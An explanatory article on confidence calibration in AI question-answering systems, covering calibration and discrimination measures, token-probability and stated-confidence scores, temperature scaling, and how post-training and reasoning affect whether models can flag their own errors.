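# Confidence calibration in AI question-answering systems, and whether unpredictable errors can be flagged in advance

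## What confidence, calibration and an advance flag mean

Confidence calibration is how closely the confidence a question-answering system assigns to its answers matches the share of those answers that are right. Weather forecasters studied calibration decades before chatbots existed. It has become pressing because large language models, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT, write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. If low confidence scores reliably marked the answers likely to be wrong, a reader could check those and rely on the rest.

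A confidence score is a number that represents the probability that an answer is correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, list three signals of a language model's confidence: the probabilities it assigns to its own words, a figure it writes out when asked ("80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. A model can be well calibrated on the first and badly on the second, or the reverse, so a claim that a model "is calibrated" means little unless it specifies the signal.

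### How one question gets different answers

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and whatever it has written so far. A random draw, weighted by those probabilities, picks the next token, and the process starts again with that token added. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

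p(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Suppose a model, asked for the capital of Australia, assigns probabilities of 0.60 to Canberra, 0.35 to Sydney and 0.05 to Melbourne. If it picks its answer at random according to these probabilities, about forty in a hundred answers will be wrong, even though the question and the model stay the same. A setting called temperature controls this random choice, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one, which raises Canberra's to about 0.74. At temperature zero the system always picks the most probable token, so in theory the answer should never change.

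In practice it sometimes does. Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, relays an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab that a server handles requests in batches, batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the arithmetic gives very slightly different results for different batch sizes. A tiny difference is enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) traced such shifts in the token probabilities across several chips, batch sizes and models. They were negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and substantial between 0.2 and 0.8, the range in which the choice between Canberra and Sydney falls. Longer answers are affected more, since each additional token is another chance for the text to diverge.

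Users cannot always turn the randomness down, so many users of current systems will see some variation between runs. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), version 1.0 of its Python library, released in August, removed the temperature setting, and Anthropic already rejected any non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

### Calibration, discrimination and their measures

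A system is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) illustrates why this is useful with a program that reads eye scans. The program would classify both a patient with a 0.1% chance of retinal disease and one with a 30% chance as probably healthy, but a doctor would treat them differently. Because the doctor's decision depends on the probability, the probability has to be calibrated.

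The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It starts by sorting N answers into M bins by confidence, for instance 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. For each bin m, which holds nₘ answers, one takes the average confidence (confₘ) and the share of right answers (accₘ), and then averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

An ECE of zero means perfect calibration. Because ECE uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, it cannot distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. For that reason, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, computed overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus accuracy. Across the eleven models they tested, average stated confidence was 88% and accuracy 79%, an overconfidence of nine points. Despite this average,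 most of the models were underconfident on the easier question sets.

The Brier score does without bins. With pᵢ for the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, it is the mean squared difference:

Brier = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. A system that always outputs 0.5 scores exactly 0.25 whatever happens, which makes a handy reference point.

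Discrimination is a separate property. It is how well the confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever the score's absolute level. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because only the order matters, halving every confidence score leaves AUROC unchanged but may ruin calibration.

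### Two systems with the same accuracy

Two imaginary systems each answer 1,000 questions and get 800 right. System A gives every answer a confidence of 0.80. System B gives 700 answers a confidence of 0.95, and 665 of them are right. It gives the other 300 a confidence of 0.45, and 135 of those are right.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 800 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
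| Brier score | 0.16 | about 0.108 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | about 0.83 |
| Errors among the low-confidence answers | no such group | 165 of 200 |

Both systems are perfectly calibrated. System A gives every answer 80% confidence, and 80% of its answers are right. System B is right on 95% of the answers it gives 95% confidence (665 of 700) and on 45% of those it gives 45% confidence (135 of 300). But System A's scores can't help anyone find an error, because all 1,000 answers have the same score. Comparing the scores of a right answer and a wrong one always produces a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

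Setting aside System B's 300 low-confidence answers catches 165 of the 200 errors, or 82.5%. The same counts give an AUROC of about 0.83. A randomly drawn right answer has a 665/800 chance of scoring 0.95, and a randomly drawn wrong one has a 165/200 chance of scoring 0.45, so the right answer scores higher in about 68.6% of draws. The two scores tie in about 28.5% of draws, and each tie counts as half. The flag also sets aside 135 right answers and misses 35 errors that scored 0.95. The score below which a system should withhold its answer depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a withheld right answer.

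So calibration alone does not flag errors. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense open their case for calibration with two models that are each right 90% of the time, only one of which flags its errors. They attribute the difference to calibration, but strictly it comes from discrimination. In their own later example, a model that always outputs 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet it gives its right and wrong answers the same confidence.

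Real measurements come close to System A. Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, tested several ways of correcting confidence scores on open-ended questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, one correction brought ECE on a set of trivia questions down to 0.013, which looks superb. The AUROC was 0.495, no better than a coin, and the Brier score was 0.249, practically what a constant 0.5 would have earned. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on questions that people had typed into Google, they cut ECE from 0.539 to 0.016 by rescaling all the scores with a single fitted constant. AUROC was 0.617 before and 0.617 after. The rescaling had made the numbers honest on average and had added no information about which answers were wrong. (Abbasli and colleagues counted an answer as right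 if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer, a crude test, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The pattern does not depend on them.)

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found models with the opposite problem: their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, but their ECE was high. This problem is easier to fix, because a few hundred graded answers are usually enough to rescale the confidence scores to match actual accuracy, while rescaling can't make scores separate right answers from wrong ones if they don't already.

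### Why ECE depends on the bins

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives the exact form of calibration error, which compares each confidence level with the true accuracy at that level. A finite set of answers may include only one at 0.83 and none at 0.84, which is too few to measure accuracy at each level. Researchers therefore group answers with similar confidence into bins, but binning can introduce error in two directions.

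Wide bins let opposite errors cancel. A system might give 500 answers at confidence 0.71, of which 79% are right, and 500 at 0.79, of which 71% are right. A single bin from 0.7 to 0.8 has average confidence 0.75 and accuracy 0.75, so ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.75 reveals a gap of 0.08 in each half, so ECE is 0.08. The single bin also hides the fact that the less accurate group has the higher confidence.

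Narrow bins hold few answers, so chance can make a well-calibrated system look miscalibrated. If a bin holds ten answers, each with a confidence of exactly 0.80 and a true 80% chance of being right, the share of right answers will still differ from 0.80 by about 0.1 on average because the sample is so small. ECE counts that difference as miscalibration. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026), a study of clinical classifiers, similarly notes that fewer bins make the estimate steadier but may obscure local failures, while more bins reveal those failures but add noise.

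Language models make matters worse by using few distinct confidence values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most common values covered at least 78% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered exactly 100 on 68% of questions, so most of its answers are as indistinguishable as System A's. When nearly all the scores are 90, 95 or 100, moving a bin's edge slightly can shift a large block of answers into another bin. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, Dai and Wang obtained an ECE of 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.095 with fifteen and 0.102 with twenty. Ten bins holding equal numbers of answers gave 0.051. The highest figure is twice the lowest, although the answers and confidence scores were identical. An ECE is therefore hard to compare with any other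 unless its binning is reported.

High accuracy can also make ECE misleadingly low, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out. A system that is right 97% of the time and always outputs 0.99 has an ECE of only 0.02, but it flags none of its errors.

### Why a proper scoring rule rewards honesty

Anyone who knows a system's overall accuracy can drive its ECE towards zero by giving that number as its confidence in every answer. This generally doesn't work with the Brier score, which Brier (1950) proposed for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually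 believe, and as strictly proper if no other report does as well.

A line of algebra shows that the Brier score qualifies. Let the true chance that an answer is right be p, and let the reported confidence be q. The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when q equals p. If the true chance is 0.7, an honest report of 0.7 receives an average penalty of 0.21, while a report of 1.0 receives 0.30.

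Squaring the distance between confidence and outcome gives a system the lowest average penalty when it reports its true chance of being right. If the penalty were the plain distance, a system that is right 70% of the time would average a penalty of 0.42 by reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 by reporting 1.0. A system trained on that rule would learn to overstate its confidence.

Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, show how a proper score divides into a part for calibration and a part for discrimination. For a system that uses a handful of confidence levels, with nₖ answers at level pₖ and a share aₖ of them right, the Brier score is

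Σₖ (nₖ / N)(pₖ − aₖ)² + Σₖ (nₖ / N) aₖ(1 − aₖ)

The first sum measures miscalibration and is zero for both imaginary systems. The second shrinks as each group gets closer to all right or all wrong, and it accounts for the entire difference between 0.16 and 0.108. Ferrer and Ramos also recommend dividing the score by that of a naive system that always gives the overall accuracy as its confidence. System A then gets 1, which means its confidence scores add no information beyond the overall accuracy, and System B gets about 0.67.

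From this they conclude that calibration measures should play no part in judging a finished system and are useful only to developers deciding whether the scale needs repair. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, by contrast, want a calibration score next to every benchmark result. They looked through nine recent model reports, including those for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figure in any. They also consider AUROC less useful in deployment, because it does not show how often answers given 0.9 confidence are correct.

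For flagging errors, Ferrer and Ramos are more convincing about what ECE can establish, since System A would get a perfect score on a calibration test. They rely on recalibration, but a correction fitted to past questions holds only as long as new questions resemble them, and Rudner and Toner stress that nothing guarantees this once a system meets unfamiliar material. Someone who has to act on a score of 0.9 needs to know whether answers with that score are still right about 90% of the time. AUROC and a Brier score together meet this need and the need to flag errors reasonably well, while ECE alone meets neither.

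### Three moments for a flag

A flag is raised when a confidence score falls below a chosen threshold. The system may then decline to answer, the reader may see a warning, or someone may run a further check. The information available for a flag depends on when it is raised.

The earliest time to flag a possible error is before the system has written anything, using only the question and the model's internal processing of it. A flag at this point takes little compute and can be used to send the question to a stronger system or a person. Its accuracy is limited because the answer is drawn at random. In the Canberra example, the best possible score before the draw is 0.60, whether the answer turns out to be Canberra or Sydney. If each of 1,000 questions had an 80% chance of a right answer, perfect knowledge of those chances would produce System A. Such a flag can therefore identify risky questions,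 but it cannot predict whether a particular draw will give a right or wrong answer.

After the system generates an answer but before anyone sees it, a checker can look at the probabilities of the words chosen, ask the question again and compare the results, or have a second model assess the answer. It can now give "Sydney" and "Canberra" different scores. These checks require extra computation and delay every answer checked, including the good ones.

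The last chance to flag an error comes after the answer arrives and before anyone acts on it. At that point the recipient can use knowledge the system lacks, and knows how serious a mistake would be; a drug dose needs more checking than a film's release date. But the answer has already influenced the recipient. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, citing earlier studies, note that people tend to act on wrong answers that sound confident and double-check right ones that sound hesitant. In chains of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps, often nobody reads the intermediate answers. The confidence score then determines whether the program acts, asks the user or stops, and an overconfident mistake passes straight into the next step.

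### Two senses of "high-variance"

People who call a system's errors "high-variance" may mean either of two things. The first, which is the main sense, is that the same system gives different answers when asked the same question again. A wrong answer that changes between runs is a varying error, and one that returns nearly every time is a repeated error. This sense is also the closer of the two to the way statistics splits error into bias and variance.

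The other sense concerns variation across questions. Michael and colleagues observe that language models can easily do tasks that people find difficult, but may make mistakes on mundane ones. Human intuition about difficulty is therefore a poor guide to where the errors are.

Rudner and Toner retell an exchange from ChatGPT's early days that fits both senses. When asked for the fastest marine mammal, the chatbot named the peregrine falcon, then the sailfish, then the falcon again. Its answer kept changing, and no person who knows what a mammal is would have given either one. But an error can easily fit only one sense. A model could repeat the same baffling error by naming the falcon in every run, or it could waver between two dates for an obscure medieval battle, which would surprise nobody.

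The two senses also require different evidence. Anyone can measure the first by asking the same question twenty times and counting how often the answer changes. The second depends on the observer's expectations, so two people can disagree about whether the same wrong answer was strange.

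## Confidence from the probabilities of the model's own words

The confidence score that takes the least extra computation uses probabilities the model already calculates when it generates an answer. One option is the probability of the whole answer, but this is the product of the token probabilities, so longer answers tend to score lower. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer scores 0.59 and a twenty-token answer scores 0.12, even though the model's confidence in each token is the same.

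The usual remedy is length normalisation, which averages the logarithms of the token probabilities. For an answer of L tokens, the score is

exp( (1 / L) × Σₜ log p(token t | question, earlier tokens) )

Both answers now score 0.9. *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the widely used choice and lists alternatives such as the lowest token probability in the answer.

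Averaging can also hide a doubtful word. Suppose a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", is practically certain of the first five words and gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.35. Treating each word as one token, the normalised score is 0.84, because the five near-certain words raise the average. The lowest token probability, 0.35, is a better warning here, but one unusual turn of phrase would lower it just as much in a correct answer. Neither number is the probability that the answer is right, so both need checking against graded answers.

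*Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) reports that average log-probability does have a practical advantage over a trained classifier. A classifier trained to recognise hard exam questions also worked for other models, but it failed on trivia, where hard questions look different. Log-probability needs no such training and carried over to trivia, because it measures how probable the answer was for the model that wrote it, whatever the kind of question.

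Multiple-choice questions remove the length problem. When the model replies with just a letter, the answer is a single token, and its probability can serve as the confidence score. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) applied this to practice material for the US medical licensing exam. Among answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96, 93% were right, compared with only 55% of answers with a similar probability from its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

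Calibration depends a good deal on how the question is laid out. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four Anthropic models, the largest with 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, provided that the prompt labelled the options with letters. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely. An ordinary multiple-choice question only requires a model to weigh the options against each other, but flagging an error requires it to judge whether any of them is right, which is harder.

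### One fact, many wordings

Outside multiple choice, a model can put the same fact in many ways, and the wordings share its probability. Two imaginary models, asked for the capital of Australia, show what goes wrong:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.30 | 0 |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 0.25 | 0 |
| "Sydney" | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Probability of the likeliest text | 0.40 | 0.55 |
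| Total probability of Canberra | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Model X puts nearly all its probability on one answer and model Y splits its probability almost evenly between two, yet Y's most likely text has the higher score. This is a failure of discrimination as well as calibration, so no rescaling of the scores can fix it.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, named the problem after the "surface forms", such as "computer" and "PC", that compete for one concept's probability. This competition can change which option gets the highest probability. In an example from *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), the right answer is "whirlpool bath", but synonyms that are not among the options take probability away from it, and "puddle" gets a higher probability. The same paper shows that this cannot happen if all the texts outside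 the list together have less probability than the gap between the top two options. Holtzman and colleagues' correction reweights each option by how likely its wording is in that kind of context before the model sees the particular question. This helps in choosing between options, but the result is no longer a probability.

The ideal measure is the total probability of all wordings with the same meaning, shown in the bottom row of the table. Nobody can list every wording of an answer, so in practice one has to estimate the total by having the model answer the same question repeatedly, or ask a question whose answer is a single token.

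### P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues took the second route. In their method, P(True), the model first answers the question freely. It then receives a new prompt containing the question and its proposed answer, and judges whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The score is the probability of "(A)". Because the verdict takes one token, it no longer matters how the model worded "Canberra".

They first tried the format on answers from existing multiple-choice sets, pairing each correct answer with a random wrong one. The largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. They then had the models judge their own answers to trivia, arithmetic, story completion, school mathematics and programming problems, which was harder. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically near 0.5. With twenty examples, calibration became reasonable,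 though the examples helped AUROC less.

It also helped to show the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them. The gain was large on short answers and smaller on programs and worked solutions. In the largest model, answers with P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than its answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers are hard to judge because they lie near the edge of what it can tell apart. In line with this, models of every size found it easier to sort the right answers of smaller models from the wrong ones. (In the same work they trained models to predict success from the question alone, a score they called P(IK), for "I know".)

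These models had no chat training and were judging answers to fairly conventional test questions, but later work still uses the idea. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) measures a model's confidence from the probabilities of a dedicated pair of tokens and trains that measure directly, alongside the usual training for correct answers. Using probabilities also avoids a problem with written scores, which cluster on a few values.

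### Temperature scaling

When a score ranks answers well but is too high or too low overall, temperature scaling is the standard repair. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, introduced it for networks that classify images and documents. Such a network, like a language model, first computes a raw number zᵢ, called a logit, for each option i. It then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive constant T beforehand:

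qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The arithmetic is the same as for the temperature that controls randomness when a model generates text, but here T changes only the reported confidence. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and as T grows, the probability of each of the K options approaches 1/K.

The fitted value of T is the one that minimises the average of −log q(right answer) over a set of graded questions not used in training. This penalty, the negative log-likelihood, is a proper scoring rule like the Brier score.

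Suppose a model always gives its chosen letter 0.97 and each of the other three 0.01. At T = 2.5 these become about 0.68 and 0.11. The penalty for a right answer rises from 0.03 to 0.39, while the penalty for a wrong one falls from 4.6 to 2.2. T = 2.5 therefore gives a lower average penalty than the unchanged probabilities if more than about 13% of answers are wrong. It is the best value if about 32% are wrong, because the reported 0.68 then equals the share of right answers.

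Guo and colleagues found that this single number was often enough. For a 110-layer image classifier, it cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A correction with thousands of fitted parameters raised ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted the graded sample.

Dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the top option and the accuracy stay the same. With two options, as in P(True), the order of confidence scores across questions also stays the same, so AUROC does not change. With three or more options, that order is only approximately preserved. For example, one question might have a top option at 0.59 and three others sharing the rest equally, while another has probabilities of 0.58 and 0.42. The first has slightly higher confidence at T = 1, but at T = 2 its confidence is 0.41 and the second's is 0.54. Such swaps can shift AUROC a little.

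Rescaling with a single parameter can also fail to correct confidence scores. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) rescaled the confidence that GPT-5-mini stated when rating the emotional tone of texts. On one dataset, temperature scaling reduced ECE only from 0.624 to 0.351, while Platt scaling, which adds a second parameter that shifts all the scores up or down, reduced it to 0.005. The Brier score after temperature scaling was 0.251, almost the same as if every answer had been given a confidence of 0.5. The likely explanation is that most of the answers were wrong, since temperature scaling can lower a two-way score to 0.5 but not below it. The same limit applies to token probabilities.

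### What post-training does to the probabilities

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token of an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant. It usually consists of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, followed by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more probable. The reward may come from a model of human preferences or from a program that checks whether the answer is right.

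In 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* compared the model's calibration before and after post-training on part of the MMLU exam questions. Before post-training, the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D matched its accuracy well, but afterwards the match was much worse. Kadavath and colleagues had found the same problem in Anthropic's models a year earlier, and had largely corrected it on three different tests by setting the temperature to 2.5.

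One explanation is the training objective. Pretraining minimises the same log penalty used to fit T, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that calibration follows naturally from this. If uniformly raising or lowering the model's larger probabilities would reduce the penalty, training should already have made that change. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the argument from tokens to meanings. Suppose a base model puts 70% of its probability on wordings of one answer in cases where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Making all those wordings less likely would improve its predictions, so a well-trained model should have learned to do so. This requires that the model can predict, before it starts writing, which answer it will probably give. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated exactly when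 no such improvement remains. They conjectured that pretraining finds these improvements, and supported the conjecture with more than 650 experiments on open-ended questions. Nearly all base models that answered directly, including very small ones, were well calibrated over meanings.

Reinforcement learning puts no comparable pressure on a model to be calibrated. If Canberra has a 70% chance of being right and Sydney 30%, a model that gives the two answers with those probabilities receives an average reward of 0.58 (0.7² + 0.3²). Always answering Canberra gives 0.70. Training therefore pushes the probability of the answer most likely to be right towards 1, however doubtful that answer is.

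Other explanations concern the reward signal and the chat format. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, cite earlier findings that reward models score confident answers higher whether or not they are right, and that training on human preferences suppresses correct alternatives. They also tested whether the chat format caused the overconfidence, because earlier studies had always tested post-trained models in that format. They ran six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on MMLU in three ways: the base model, the post-trained model with a plain prompt, and the post-trained model with the chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's.

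Average ECE rose from 0.06 for the base models to 0.19 after post-training, and to 0.22 with the chat template, so most of the increase came from post-training. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 percentage points after post-training and another 1.1 with the template. The ECE of P(True), averaged over the six models, rose from about 0.10 in base models to 0.29 in chat models. Part of this increase seems to depend on whose answer the model is judging. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved the same answer from the assistant's turn to the user's, average P(True) fell by 0.16 and its ECE by about 0.10. A user with access to the probabilities can make this change without retraining the model.

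So the GPT-4 finding still holds for recent open models. It is harder to check for the newest commercial models, because the comparison requires the base model, which companies with closed models seldom release.

Post-training may not always harm calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The version with only supervised fine-tuning stayed fairly well calibrated, like the base model, while the one further trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers became markedly miscalibrated. This fits the explanation from the training objective, since supervised fine-tuning keeps the log penalty. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports mixed results on trivia questions. Two models trained to reason by supervised fine-tuning alone had ECEs 0.073 and 0.015 higher than their non-reasoning counterparts, and one trained by reinforcement learning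 alone had an ECE 0.042 higher. Models that went through both stages improved. Supervised fine-tuning alone may have raised ECE because the log penalty rewards matching the training examples. If those examples are confident solutions written by a stronger model, imitating them won't necessarily make the weaker model's probabilities fit its own accuracy.

Temperature scaling does not always undo the damage either. In one experiment in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), the method reduced the ECE of a preference-trained model from 0.195 to 0.113, while further training aimed at calibration reduced it to 0.024.

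Flagging errors, though, depends more on whether a model still gives right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones after post-training. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) examined 14 chat models on five multiple-choice sets. Most were clearly overconfident, and more accurate models were no better calibrated. But the probability of the chosen letter still separated right answers from wrong ones, and did so better in more accurate models. Average AUROC ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, whose answers were barely more accurate than guesses, to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo. Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it. Even with an AUROC of 0.86, some wrong answers get high probabilities, including repeated errors, which have high probabilities by definition.

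### When the model reasons first

Most of this evidence comes from models that answer immediately. Many current models first write out a long chain of reasoning, which largely settles the answer before they reach the answer token. Michael and colleagues had planned to compare token probabilities with stated confidence, but realized that the comparison would be unsound, because once a model has written that the answer should be C, the probability of "C" in the final line mostly reflects that sentence.

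Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, sampled 64 reasoned answers per question from three small Qwen3 models. The final token had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to 99.9% of the answers, whether the answer was right or wrong. They then replaced the models' reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different label. The models switched to the new label in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The final token's probability measures how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, which has little to do with whether the reasoning is sound.

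This also limits how much reinforcement learning can improve calibration. Reinforcement learning makes some of the model's sampled answers more likely, and almost none of these samples had a moderate probability on the final token. Yaldiz and colleagues got much better calibration from supervised fine-tuning, with an ECE of 6% against 15% for reinforcement learning on one set of common-sense questions with the largest model. But the fine-tuned models learned to give the label directly, without reasoning, so the comparison changes both the training method and whether the model reasons. The researchers propose keeping reinforcement learning for the reasoning and training the final token separately, with a target of full confidence when the answer is right and an even spread over the options when it is wrong. On the same questions, this lowered ECE from 15% to 11% and accuracy from 84% to 82%.

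Reasoning also interferes with calibration over meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models became underconfident on school mathematics when they reasoned before answering. The most common answer was almost always right, but it led by a modest margin because many chains of reasoning reached wrong answers.

### When the provider hides the probabilities

All of these scores require access to token probabilities. Temperature scaling can use the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the logits, because the two differ only by a constant, which cancels out. A provider therefore only needs to reveal the probability of every option for temperature scaling to work. If it returns only text, the user cannot get the length-normalised score, the probability of the letter or the direct reading of P(True).

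Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, notes that for many widely deployed models, the confidence they state when asked is the only measure available. In four models that answered two multiple-choice sets without reasoning, the probabilities of the answer letters predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for confidence stated as a number. Once the probabilities were known, stated confidence added almost nothing to the prediction. Lacking access to the probabilities probably matters less for models that reason first, since their final-token probabilities are poor predictors of correctness.

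Two methods can partly substitute for reading a model's probabilities directly. Geng and colleagues describe running an open "surrogate" model on the same question and using its probabilities instead, which assumes that the same questions are hard for both models. The other method is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and count its answers. If a model would answer "True" with probability 0.8, the share of "True" in twenty replies estimates that probability with a typical error of about 0.09, but this takes twenty queries instead of one.

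## Asking a model how sure it is, and training it to say

Users can ask a chatbot how likely its answer is to be right, usually by requesting a number from 0 to 100 along with the answer. This works even when the provider hides the token probabilities, and it adds only a few tokens to the reply. Some researchers ask for the number in a second message, after the answer. Others have the model divide 100% among the options of a multiple-choice question, or pick a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high", which they convert into a number.

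But a model produces "90" the same way it produces "Canberra", by drawing a likely next token. Pretraining rewards it for writing the percentages that people write, and people like round numbers. Post-training often rewards an assured tone. Neither does much to make the model write "90" only when it is right nine times in ten. Dai and Wang found that a model's three most common scores account for most of the scores it gives, which looks a lot like habit. A habitual number can still be informative if it mostly accompanies right answers.

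Researchers have tested in two ways whether a model's stated confidence reflects knowledge or habit. If it reflects knowledge, it should fall when a question gets harder with little change in wording, and stay the same when someone rephrases the request without changing the question.

### Making a question harder without changing it

Michael and colleagues studied eleven models, which averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. Hard questions usually also differ from easy ones in topic, length and style, so a change in confidence between two question sets could have many causes. The researchers designed a test called LifeEval to avoid this problem, and they preregistered the study, committing to their main analyses in advance.

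In LifeEval, the model is given a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and guesses the age at death. It then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Questions that read almost the same can differ greatly in difficulty. Guessing within 20 years is easy for a man who has already lived to 80, but guessing within one year is very hard when the model knows almost nothing about the person.

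The true probability comes from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. For each age i, a table gives qᵢ, the chance that a person who reaches that age dies before the next birthday. The chance that someone now aged a will live to age i is

Sᵢ = (1 − qₐ)(1 − qₐ₊₁) … (1 − qᵢ₋₁)

and a guess g with a margin of r years is right with probability

p = Σ Sᵢ qᵢ, summed over the ages from g − r to g + r.

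Here each answer has a known probability to compare with the stated one. With an ordinary trivia question, a researcher sees only whether the answer was right, and needs many answers to estimate how often those given with 80% confidence are correct.

At the one-year margin, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, and their guesses had a 9.6% chance of being right. At the twenty-year margin, they stated 80.5%, and their guesses had a 92.0% chance of being right. Stated confidence rose by 46 percentage points while the true probability rose by 82. A straight line through both results crosses the line of perfect calibration at about 66%, with the models overconfident below that point and underconfident above it.

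Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. One explanation, which Michael and colleagues favour, is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so changes too little when accuracy changes. Whether a model appears overconfident therefore depends partly on how hard the questions are. On the other question sets, the models were overconfident about logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6%, and about a set of ready-made answers, roughly half of them false by design. All but the smallest model were underconfident on school science and reading comprehension. The overall nine-point overconfidence would have been smaller with more science questions and fewer logic puzzles.

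The average also hides large differences between models. In LifeEval, Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, stated 79.8% confidence on average when its guesses had a 53.0% chance of being right. Its overconfidence grew by almost exactly one point for each point of added difficulty, as it would if its stated confidence did not vary with the margin. Among the five reasoning models, stated confidence averaged 53.5% and the true probability 54.2%, and the correlation between the two was 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other six models. This shows that stated confidence can follow difficulty closely, but it does not isolate reasoning as the cause, because these five were mostly stronger models in other ways too and the life tables may have been in the training data. Rounding seems fairly harmless, since Claude Sonnet 4 gave a multiple of five 98.8% of the time and still had an ECE of only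 0.063.

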